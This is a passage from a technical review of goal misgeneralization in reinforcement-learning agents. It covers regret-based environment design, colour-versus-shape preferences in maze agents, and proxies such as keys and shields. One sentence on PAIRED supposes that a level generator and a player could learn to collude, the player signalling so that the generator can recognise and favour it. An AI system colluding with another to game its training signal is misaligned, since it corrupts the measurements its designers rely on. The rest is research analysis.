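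Conversely, a policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every distribution of levels must be within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret. The objective therefore amounts to doing nearly as well as possible in every level, and the remaining difficulty is finding such a policy. If the adversary finds only a distribution within $\eta$ of the worst one, the bound loosens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\eta$.

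### What the guarantee assumes

The space that the adversary searches must include every deployment level. Once the search finds levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy, the designer must also be able to train the agent on them with a reward that favours the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that reward functions may be wrong in exactly these corner cases. In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, it was not settled which reward was right.

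The result also depends on the assumption that the policy sees the whole level. If two mazes look the same to the agent, but a goal worth 1 is on the left in one and on the right in the other, the agent can do no better than guess, with a regret of 0.5 on an even mixture. A policy with a regret of 0.4 in some unrelated distinguishing level can then still count as minimax optimal, because its worst case is no worse than 0.5. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adversary in this position samples only levels where regret can't fall any further, even if the agent could still improve elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound for partially observable levels, which adds this unavoidable regret to $\varepsilon$, and suggest addressing the problem with a refinement similar to Beukman and colleagues'.

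Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an adversary that looked for levels where the agent scored badly, instead of levels with high regret. In the cheese maze, for most training distributions, around 80% of the levels it stored had walls cutting the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% in the ordinary supply. The agents failed to learn even the easy levels. An impossible level has the lowest possible return but zero regret, so a regret-based search gives it no priority.

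### Three gridworlds and two ways of finding levels

The test environments are 13 by 13 grids in which each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent's input is a stack of yes-or-no grids called channels, such as those for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. Each environment has two level generators, and the training distribution mixes them so that a share $\alpha$ of levels comes from the second. The last column below gives the approximate $\alpha$ at which agents given ordinary training stopped misgeneralizing.

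| Environment | Proxy | First generator | Second generator | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys for their own sake | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

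All three adapt designs by Langosco and colleagues. The generators match the definitions only approximately, especially with keys and chests, where the best collection order depends on the layout and a detour for extra keys is sometimes worthwhile.

Ordinary training here is domain randomization, which draws new levels from the fixed mixture throughout. The two regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 levels. Robust prioritized level replay either samples new levels and estimates the agent's regret on them, or trains the agent on stored levels and updates their estimates. It keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL does the same but also makes random edits to stored levels, 12 at a time, and considers the edited levels for the store. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls, the mouse's starting point, and individual keys and chests. They couldn't move the cheese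 or the dish, or change the number of keys and chests, so they could produce a distinguishing level only from one that was already distinguishing.

Both methods need an estimate of regret. The practical estimate is the highest return any version of the agent has achieved in a level, minus the current agent's average return in that level. The other estimate replaces the highest return achieved with the exact best possible return. In the cheese mazes, this is $\gamma^{d-1}$ for a shortest path of $d$ steps, with $\gamma=0.999$. If the cheese is 20 steps from the start, a mouse that sits in the corner has a regret of about 0.98, and one that takes the shortest path has none. For keys and chests, the exact calculation requires trying 21,600 orders of collection per level, which suggests that it quickly becomes impractical outside toy problems.

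### How far regret-based selection helped

In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, every regret-based method generalised as intended when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, and some needed fewer. Domain randomization needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. At that lowest share, the published settings imply that domain randomization would sample only about 16 distinguishing levels in 200 million steps, assuming a new level for every 128-step run. Replay methods sample about twice as many levels for the same amount of training, but their larger advantage is that they can return to the useful ones.

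The proposed mechanism is also directly visible in the data. In every case but one, the adversary chose distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the underlying mixture. Agents that failed to reach the cheese usually scored well on the proxy goal, so poor maze navigation alone did not explain their failures.

The regret-based methods may have had an unfair advantage, because they used the same number of training steps but their extra sampling roughly doubled the running time, from about 40 to 80 minutes for the cheese environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues partly address this by training longer on cheese on a dish. At a share of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

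The dish environment also separates the effect of the levels from that of the input. The agent received six identical channels for the dish and one for the cheese, because otherwise the two objects would be interchangeable. With a single dish channel, all methods were somewhat robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding channels made agents trained with domain randomization much more likely to pursue the dish but hardly affected those trained with regret-based methods. The reward was the same throughout, so this fits Brown and Young's account, in which how strongly a feature registers determines whether the agent pursues it when the reward doesn't. A few well-chosen levels can apparently outweigh that bias.

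### Where the algorithms fell short of the theorem

The second theorem holds however rare distinguishing levels are in the ordinary supply, because its adversary can choose any level. The adversaries used in practice have to come across a level before they can keep it. As $\alpha$ fell, they presented fewer distinguishing levels, and most of the methods eventually misgeneralized. Replay with the practical regret estimate was the least robust overall. Heat maps for cheese in the corner also showed particular cheese positions where an agent still failed.

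In keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than domain randomization, the only case in which selecting levels made results worse. The cause is probably that the estimate relies on the highest return on record, which is too low because an agent rarely collects the few chests in a distinguishing level quickly by luck. If no version of the agent has done better than the current one, the estimated regret is zero, however large the true regret is, and ACCEL multiplies the wrong levels. This is a problem for the whole approach, because an agent that consistently pursues a proxy never records the return it could have got by pursuing the intended goal.

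*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, a 2026 paper on generated training worlds, notes that practical methods still rely on substitutes for regret, because computing it exactly requires the optimal policy. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, find that current approximations fail to identify challenging levels. They propose maximised negative advantage and report that it beats the existing estimates. When they combine it with a generator that gets more frequent feedback, the combination outperforms other methods, most clearly in larger environments. However, they aim at general zero-shot performance, and an estimate that is good at finding hard mazes may not be as good at finding mazes that expose a wrong goal.

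Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate the best return. An earlier method, PAIRED, similarly trains two players, while a level generator looks for levels that one finds easy and the other hard. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the generator benefits from helping the favoured player succeed, so the two may learn to collude, with the player returning to states that let the generator recognise it. The difference between the two players' scores would then partly measure favouritism.

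Other researchers are moving from regret to learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves some of the time. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an argument that regret estimates track success poorly and become noisy when rewards are sparse. Learnability may be a poor fit for goal misgeneralization, however. An agent that reliably runs to the corner almost never solves a level where the cheese is far from the corner, so that level would score low on learnability and the search would pass over it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability for this purpose when they wrote.

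### A distinction that no training level contains

Suppose that every goal object the generator can produce is yellow. Two policies that act alike in all of its levels have the same regret in each level, and therefore the same worst-case regret, even if they would treat a red object differently. Even a perfect adversary can't tell them apart. With the colour and shape weights used earlier, every pair of weights that satisfies $w_c+w_s=1$ has zero regret in every maze with a yellow line. The second theorem still holds, but only because it doesn't cover mazes the generator can't produce.

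Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, study a related guarantee in which the test distribution must be a reweighting of the training distribution, so it cannot include cases that had no weight in training. Environment design is more flexible because the adversary can choose anything the generator can make, whether or not training included it. The adversary is still limited to the features the generator can vary, and everything else stays fixed. *COvolve* (2026) gives the number and position of obstacles and the size of the grid as examples of features that can vary, and *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes the field's aim as agents that generalise across all possible parameter settings.

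Abdel Sadek and colleagues show the difference between the two limits by setting $\alpha$ to zero. With the standard edits, ACCEL had no distinguishing level to copy. When they allowed edits that put the cheese in a random place, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and could prevent misgeneralization. The designer of those edits had to treat the cheese's position as something that could vary, but didn't have to suspect that the agent would learn "go to the corner". The experiment is weak evidence for regret itself, though, because random placement already produces mostly distinguishing levels.

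Another experiment tested whether agents can go somewhat beyond the levels they trained on. The second generator placed the cheese only within a square region around the corner, while the test put it anywhere. Domain randomization did badly at every region size. Some regret-based agents pursued cheese outside the region, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting. A new cheese position is also only mildly novel, because the input already has a cell for every square.

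A new kind of object would be a harder case. The input has channels only for the kinds of object that the designers listed, so an agent in the corner environment could not see a dish. Regret-based selection does not change this input format. It changes which situations the agent meets during training, while it still receives reward, and the network is fixed by the time of the test. When such an agent fetches cheese from the middle of a maze in the test, it has usually been rewarded for doing so in similar mazes, so its success is poor evidence that agents extend a goal to new distinctions on their own.

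A richer generator would cover more situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention simulators, generative models of environments and learned world models, and COvolve uses language models to generate environments. But each new situation also needs a correct reward, which is harder for the designer to supply when the situation is less familiar. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that a different approach may be necessary. They point to work by Trinh and colleagues in which an agent detects that a situation is unfamiliar and accepts a penalty to ask an expert what to do.

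## Coloured shapes in mazes: which feature of the goal object the agent kept

A search for high-regret levels can't separate a goal's colour from its shape if every goal the generator draws is a yellow line. Three studies have looked at what maze agents do when they first encounter objects that separate the two, and the results differ. In 2022, the agent usually chose the object that matched its training goal in colour. In 2026, agents in a different maze with different objects usually chose the one that matched in shape. Neither choice is correct unless the designer has specified what the agent should collect.

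### The yellow gem, 89% of the time

Because Langosco and colleagues placed the yellow line at random in training, the agent couldn't rely on position as it had in CoinRun. In the test, it chose the yellow gem rather than the red line 89% of the time (n = 102). That figure excludes runs in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner.

With 102 runs, sampling error is about six percentage points either way, so the preference is not in doubt. The bigger worry is what the agent could see, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a maze of 25 by 25 squares, each square is then two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely in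 about half and the gem in about a fifth. When visible, they were patches of one to four coloured pixels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore call the original evidence relatively weak. It is still some evidence that the agent preferred the gem. If the line was invisible in half of the runs and the agent took the gem in all of those, it must also have taken the gem in about 78% of the runs where it could see the line to reach 89% overall. The more serious problem is that a two-pixel line has almost no shape, so an agent that relied on colour may have had little else to rely on.

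### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version in which the maze is always 5 by 5 squares and has no dead ends, so the agent never has to cross one object to reach the other. They also redrew both objects in pure colours, because the original gem was a slightly different yellow from the line and the original red line had a few yellow pixels. These changes cut the GPU time for a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on over 10 million episodes.

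Most of the experiments used 100 trained agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Each agent then ran through the same 1,000 unseen mazes. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one takes about 96, so a long episode indicates a capability failure. An agent heading for one object also steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so reaching one object first in 80% of runs counts as a full preference.

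With a red line and a yellow gem, most agents kept their skills and strongly preferred the gem, as in 2022. But when a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line. This is odd if the agents simply valued yellow more than lines, because they should then have chosen the red and green lines equally rarely. With a blue line, some agents navigated badly.

The explanation starts from the format of the image, which reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green. On a black background, the objects look like this:

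| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |
| Blue line | nothing | nothing | line |

An agent can find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and the reward is the same either way. If it relies on green, it can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem, but a green line looks the same to it as the training goal. An agent that relies on red has the opposite preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that part of the apparent choice between colour and shape comes from this arbitrary choice of channel.

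They tested the idea on 100 more agents, trained and tested on plain black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines helped predict its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The relationship was reasonably strong, with an $R^2$ of 0.56, but weaker than they had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape as well.

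Reading only the green channel can explain why an agent passes up the red line, but it can't explain on its own why the agent prefers the green line to the yellow gem. The green line and the gem are equally bright in that channel, so the agent must be telling them apart by shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only one colour channel shows the goal, and expected no misgeneralization. But when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half of the agents pursued the line and about half the gem. The researchers don't explain this split. They noticed that agents trained on red lines seemed to avoid green and blue ones, perhaps because the agents took them for walls. A yellow line also contains green, so avoiding green could have led some agents to the gem, but the researchers didn't test that.

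### What changed when only the seed changed

Agents trained with the same reward and procedure could prefer different objects depending only on the random seed. To look for rarer cases, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well. Another, Agent-2875, did worse than a random agent when both objects were lines in a single pure colour.

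They estimate that such outliers occur about once in 500 agents, but one case among 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. They also found their outliers by searching 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, which will nearly always turn up something. Still, each measurement rests on 1,000 mazes, so Agent-439's preference is unlikely to be noise. A designer who tests one trained agent may therefore learn little about what another run of the same training would produce.

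### Twelve objects and one or two stages of training

In May 2026, Brown and Young published a study of how a sequence of goals shapes what an agent pursues later. Their mazes were 8-by-8 grids in which each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. The 12 training goals were crosses, pluses, diamonds and rings in black, red or blue. Each agent trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second for another 3 million. The main analysis covers 108 agents.

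They then offered each agent all 276 pairs of the 24 test objects, which included green objects, circles and hollow diamonds that no agent had trained on. These tests were zero-shot, but in the second stage of training the agents were rewarded for reaching a new goal, and the whole network, including the encoder, could change. The two-stage agents therefore show what happens to an old preference when later training rewards a new goal without ever contradicting that preference.

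To summarise the tests, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the agent picks $A$ over $B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 points corresponds to picking $A$ about 76% of the time, and a lead of 400 to about 91%. The scoring includes "no goal" as a competitor with a fixed score of zero, because some episodes ended before the agent reached either object. Most objects scored below zero, meaning the agents typically didn't pursue them.

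A single list of scores can't represent every possible set of choices, such as those of an agent that prefers a red cross to a blue ring, the ring to a black plus, and the plus to the cross. Brown and Young checked how much this matters by fitting the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicting the rest. The scores correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding those where its rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points. So for most purposes, it is reasonable to talk about how much an agent values an object.

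A feature's score is the average over the objects that have it. By this measure, shape usually influenced an agent's later choices more than colour did, and the cross influenced them most. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the lowest average score of any feature, and agents trained on black goals went by shape instead.

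Training on one feature could also change the value of another that the goal didn't have. Brown and Young call this feature confusion. Because of it, an unfamiliar shape or colour doesn't start out neutral in the enlarged part of the test. In their fitted model, for instance, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, which no agent had trained on.

### Old values persist and can block new ones

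One agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It ended up valuing crosses, but unlike an agent trained only on the red cross, it also kept strong preferences for blue things and diamonds. The same pattern held across the two-stage agents, with features that appeared only in the first goal scoring much higher than they did for comparable agents whose first goal had a different colour or shape instead.

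Whether this persistence is a fault again depends on what the designer intended. An agent that still pursues blue diamonds is behaving as intended if the second stage was meant to add a goal, but not if it was meant to replace the first one. The reward in the second stage is consistent with either intention, because the second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first goal also affected how much the agent learned from the second. An agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross developed a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on the red cross from scratch. Its preference for red grew stronger instead. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food from a light learns little about a tone later added to the light.

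As a result, the order of training mattered when the goals had a feature in common, and agents often valued a shape much less if they trained on it second. Brown and Young saw no strong order effects when the goals had no features in common. They also found that agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more of the test objects.

The training curves fit this account. Many agents' rewards dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered, but some agents' rewards never dropped, because the new goal contained a feature they already pursued. Such an agent earns reward from the start, so training puts little pressure on it to change.

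### Latent policy gradients, step by step

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers, $w$, and simulates training on those. An object has a list $\phi$ of ten features, with a 1 for each one it has, such as red and cross, and a 0 for the others. Its value is

$$v=\phi\cdot Sw,$$

where $S$ is the table of feature strengths introduced earlier. If the maze contains only the goal, the agent reaches it with probability

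$$\Pi=\frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}},$$

where the 1 in the denominator stands for reaching nothing. The simulated training then adjusts $w$ to increase

$$J=\Pi+\tau h(\Pi),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second rewards some randomness, and it stops the values from growing without limit. Each step moves $w$ in the direction in which $J$ increases fastest:

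$$\nabla_w J=(1-\tau v)\,\Pi(1-\Pi)\,S^{T}\phi.$$

Take a red cross, and suppose that red has a strength of 1, cross has a strength of 2, and there are no interactions between features. Set $\tau=0.7$ and start both weights at zero. The goal's value is then 0 and $\Pi$ is 0.5, so the first step is

$$\Delta w = 1\times 0.5\times 0.5\times(1,2)=(0.25,\;0.5).$$

Multiplying the weights by the strengths again gives the new values. Red is now worth 0.25 and cross 1, so the goal is worth 1.25. Strength counts twice, once when the weights change and once when they turn into values, so a feature that registers twice as strongly ends up with four times the value. The next step is less than a tenth as large. The process settles when $v=1/\tau\approx1.43$, and the simulated agent then reaches its goal about 81% of the time.

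If training starts from weights $w_0$ and runs until it settles, the final weights are

$$w=w_0+\frac{\tau^{-1}-\phi\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi.$$

A second stage uses the same formula, with $w_0$ set to the final $w$ from the first stage. The numerator is the value the new goal still lacks. If the agent already values one of the goal's features, the numerator is smaller, so the new feature gains less.

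The table below applies this to goals that share a colour, with all features equally strong and all weights starting at zero. Each entry is a fraction of the goal's value at the end of training.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the agent trains on the diamond first, it learns half as much about the cross, the value of red increases, and the diamond's value stays the same. For a blue diamond followed by a red cross, all four features would end at 0.5 in either order, which is consistent with the lack of strong order effects when goals share no features.

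The formula also shows why old values persist. In this simplified version, each step changes only the values of the current goal's features, so the second stage leaves the values of blue and of diamonds unchanged. If the training maze contains a second object, which Brown and Young call a distractor, that object's features are updated too. With equal strengths and zero weights, training on a red cross in mazes that also contain a red ring raises the value of cross twice as much as that of red in the first step, and lowers that of ring. The distractor serves the same purpose as a distinguishing level, because going to the nearest red object no longer always earns the reward.

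### How well the predictions did

Brown and Young fitted $S$, $\tau$ and a common starting weight, 57 numbers in all, to the choices of 298 agents, including some trained with distractors. The data cover about 82,000 agent-and-pair combinations. For each agent, their program simulates the training history and compares the predicted choices with the observed ones. It then adjusts the 57 numbers to reduce the mismatch.

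They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Guessing that all three outcomes are equally likely gives a divergence of 0.368. Their model gives 0.151, and 0.153 on training histories it wasn't fitted to, so overfitting is not a serious concern. Fitting a separate value for every agent and object, which takes 7,152 numbers, still leaves a divergence of 0.092. The model therefore removes a little under four fifths of the error that any model of this general form could remove.

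A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also did fairly well on agents with two, scoring 0.185 against 0.378 for guessing. This is the more impressive result, because the data used to fit that version did not include the effect of a second goal.

For individual choices, the model picked the right favourite in 87.71% of clear cases. This drops to 79.03% when only the choice between the two objects is counted, leaving out the chance that the agent reaches neither. So some of the model's success comes from predicting how often the agent will reach either object.

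Brown and Young also tested versions of the model with parts removed. A version that uses only the last training goal does much worse, with a mismatch of 0.204, so an agent's history clearly matters. A version that uses both goals but ignores their order has a mismatch of 0.153, almost as good as the full model. Order effects exist, but they explain little of the variation between agents, and Brown and Young suggest that their model may not capture them fully. Removing the interactions between features raises the mismatch to 0.177, so feature confusion matters more for prediction than order.

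The study also covers only one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages, and it uses a single seed for each training history. Brown and Young argue that the many similar histories partly make up for using a single seed. That is reasonable for the averages, but less so for single agents, such as the one that kept its preference for blue diamonds, because changing the seed alone changed the results a lot in the 2023 mazes.

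### Colour in 2022, shape in 2026

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the 2026 agents didn't always go by shape. Putting Brown and Young's fitted numbers into the formula for the final weights gives predictions for the kind of choice Langosco and colleagues set up between an object with the training shape and one with the training colour. These predictions come from the model, not from observed runs.

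| Trained on | Offered | Takes the same shape | Takes the same colour | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross, red plus | 57% | 12% | 32% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond, red plus | 23% | 48% | 29% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond, red ring | 33% | 25% | 42% |

Replacing the cross with a diamond reverses the preference. Then replacing the plus with a ring restores it, because in the fitted model, training on diamonds makes pluses more attractive and rings less so. Langosco and colleagues tested only one training object against one pair, so even perfect measurements would be weak evidence that agents generally prefer colour to shape.

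The experiments also differ in nearly everything else that might matter:

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek, simplified maze | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
| Width of a maze square | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | about 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Shapes in training | line | line | cross, plus, diamond, ring |
| Colours in training | yellow | mostly yellow or white, some red | black, red, blue |
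| Network | residual convolutional network | the same type | plain network with three convolutional layers |
| Training steps | 200 million | 10 million | 3 million per stage |

Pixel size may be part of the explanation, since the original agent often had only a few pixels to judge a shape by, but it can't be all of it. In the 5 by 5 maze the shapes were clearly visible, and with the original textured backgrounds, most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

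The experiments also differ in how their colours overlap. Yellow shares one channel with red and another with green, so in the earlier mazes a "different" colour could be half the same to the agent, or invisible. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use a separate channel. This makes their comparison of colour and shape cleaner, but it also means that the earlier experiments measured something slightly different.

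Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to their type of network, and cite earlier findings that convolutional networks tend to classify objects by shape more than colour. But a convolutional architecture doesn't by itself guarantee this. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three types of image classifier, one of them a residual convolutional network, on pictures of simple objects in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. When they tested the classifiers on pictures where these cues disagreed, all three types classified mainly by colour, and the result held over ten random seeds. The pictures were 64 by 64 pixels, the same size as in the first two maze studies.

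Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by simplicity. A rule based on colour has a shorter description, and far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple rules than complicated ones. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), a network likewise favoured a low-level cue over a more abstract one when both were equally present. The abstract cue took by far the longest to learn, so the proposed explanation is that training settles on whichever solution it can reach sooner. Both accounts fit the 2022 maze result, but neither predicts that an agent would prefer a cross to red unless a cross is simpler for that particular network to detect.

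A more recent proposal is that networks learn whichever features vary most in the raw data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) supports this with coloured digits, where colour accounts for much of the variation between images. The proposal is hard to apply to the mazes, because an agent that trains on a single object never sees a goal of another colour or shape. Such an agent has to learn to tell the goal from the walls, the floor and its own marker.

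The feature an agent keeps may depend on how well each feature makes the goal stand out from the rest of the picture, and there is some evidence for this in the studies. Black goals in the 2026 mazes matched the walls, and agents trained on them relied on shape. In the 2023 mazes, the textured backgrounds were unevenly spread across the colour channels, and agents treated red and green lines quite differently. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the textures with plain grey, that difference disappeared. But contrast with the background doesn't obviously explain why a red cross and a red diamond led to opposite preferences. Nobody in these studies trained one network on the other studies' objects, which would be the most direct way to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the pictures.

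An agent's choice between two features also may not show which one it usually relies on. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise a well-known test that shows image classifiers the shape of one thing with the texture of another, because a classifier may pick the more conspicuous cue in a conflict while relying more on the other in ordinary images. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they suppressed texture but only 28% when they scrambled local shape. Medical-imaging models relied more on colour, and remote-sensing models more on texture.

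The choice between the yellow gem and the red line is a conflict test of the same kind. An agent that takes the yellow gem might still need shape to find its goal in an ordinary maze, for example to tell a yellow line from a patch of yellowish background. An experimenter could test this by putting one object at a time in the maze, first with its colour removed and then with its outline scrambled, and recording how often the agent still reaches it.

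## Keys and shields: useful objects that agents keep collecting

In the colour and shape experiments, the agent pursued features of objects that had earned it reward. Two other designs from 2022 involve objects that earn no reward themselves but help the agent get it, such as a key that opens a chest. When an agent keeps pursuing the key for its own sake, Langosco and colleagues call its proxy an instrumental goal. An agent can easily pick up such a proxy because it has to learn to seek the useful object to do well at all, and the proxy becomes visible only once the object stops being useful.

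### More keys than chests

In 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a test in which an agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it walks over, any key opens any chest, and opening a chest uses up both. Only opening chests earns reward. In training, keys are scarce and chests are plentiful, so an agent that only looks for keys will keep running into chests. Barnett hoped the agent would learn to collect as many keys as possible and would keep doing so in a maze with many keys and few chests, where this earns very little.

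Training doesn't discourage this because every key there has a chest to open. Opening a chest removes one key and one chest, so the difference between the number of keys left (including those the agent holds) and the number of chests left never changes during an episode. A training maze that starts with $n$ keys and $2n$ chests therefore always has $n$ more chests than keys. The test maze starts with $2n$ keys and $n$ chests, so there are always $n$ keys too many. Useless keys were impossible in training, even though the test only changes the proportions of familiar objects.

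Langosco and colleagues built the environment by adapting Heist, another Procgen game. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened.

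An agent that collected keys but never went to a chest would have earned no reward in training, so the proxy must include some chest visits. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent may have learned this goal because keys give more frequent feedback than chests.

Collecting useless keys delays the agent's later rewards. A detour of $d$ steps multiplies their value by $\gamma^d$. The discount factor was 0.999, so a 20-step detour reduces that value by about 2% and a 100-step detour by about 10%. Average return was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes, and delay alone probably doesn't explain this. Either the agent also left chests unopened, as it did when it chased its inventory, or the test mazes offered less reward to begin with. If both kinds of maze contained the same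 total number of objects, the second explanation is wrong, because the number of chests the agent can open depends on whichever is scarcer, keys or chests, and that limit would be the same in both.

Ordinary training also led to the same failure outside Heist, in the gridworld version from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

### Apples, shields and monsters

Langosco and colleagues had to change the maze to make the keys useless, but Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, changed only the length of the episode. Their Monster Gridworld is a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent earns 1 point for each apple. The monsters chase the agent, and it loses 1 point when one collides with it, unless it holds a shield. In that case, the collision destroys the monster and uses up the shield. Monsters have a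 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent can't outrun them for long. It can hold up to ten shields but earns nothing for picking them up. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples when there are none.

For each of three episode lengths (25, 100 and 200 steps), Shah and colleagues trained ten agents with different random seeds for at least 3 billion steps. They dropped the best and worst of each ten, then ran each of the other eight through 100 episodes of 200 steps. They also ran a randomly moving agent to estimate how many shields an agent picks up by accident.

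The agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. Monsters were almost always on the grid during the first 25 steps, so these agents had little experience of a grid without them. Later in the test episodes, trained agents had often destroyed every monster, but the 25-step agents kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. The 100-step agents behaved almost identically to the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at roughly the same rate as the random agent.

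On average, the 25-step agents fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there were monsters. This average could come from eight agents that each had a moderate preference, or from a few with a strong preference and others with none. The experiments with coloured shapes showed that changing the seed can make agents differ that much.

### When a shield is worth the detour

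Suppose that the agent collects $a$ apples per step when it concentrates on them, that each surviving monster hits it $m$ times per step on average, and that the episode has $T$ steps left. A detour of $d$ steps to fetch a shield costs the agent $ad$ apples. The shield then removes one monster, which would otherwise have kept hitting the agent for the remaining $T-d$ steps. Leaving out discounting, the detour gains

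$$\Delta = m(T-d)-ad.$$

The table below uses made-up values of $a=0.2$ and $d=3$, with $m=0.1$ while there are monsters.

| Situation | Steps left | Hits avoided | Apples given up | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monsters present, start of a short episode | 25 | 2.2 | 0.6 | +1.6 |
| Monsters present, near the end | 9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| No monsters | 150 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

When there are no monsters, a shield isn't worth fetching, however much time remains. An agent that makes 20 of these detours after the last monster has gone gives up 12 apples. Even while monsters remain, an extra shield is useless, like an extra key, if the agent already has one shield for each monster.

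Training on short episodes barely penalises the mistake. Suppose the agent clears the grid in one of every 50 training episodes and has time for one pointless detour, which loses it 0.6 points, before the episode ends. Its average loss is 0.6/50, or 0.012 points per episode. Shah and colleagues point out that training still provided the relevant information, since the agent earned points for apples and never for picking up a shield.

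### Longer episodes as an enlargement

Running the agent for longer effectively enlarges its state space, because it can then reach situations it almost never reached in training. To clear the grid in 25 steps, the agent would have to pick up a shield every five steps on average and also run into all five monsters.

This kind of enlargement is easy to overlook because the grid and its rules haven't changed, and a grid without monsters was a possible state from the start. A designer could confirm that the agent will face the same environment after training and still miss the problem. The situations an agent reaches also depend partly on its skill, so an agent that is bad at destroying monsters would seldom reach the part of the episode that reveals its preference for shields.

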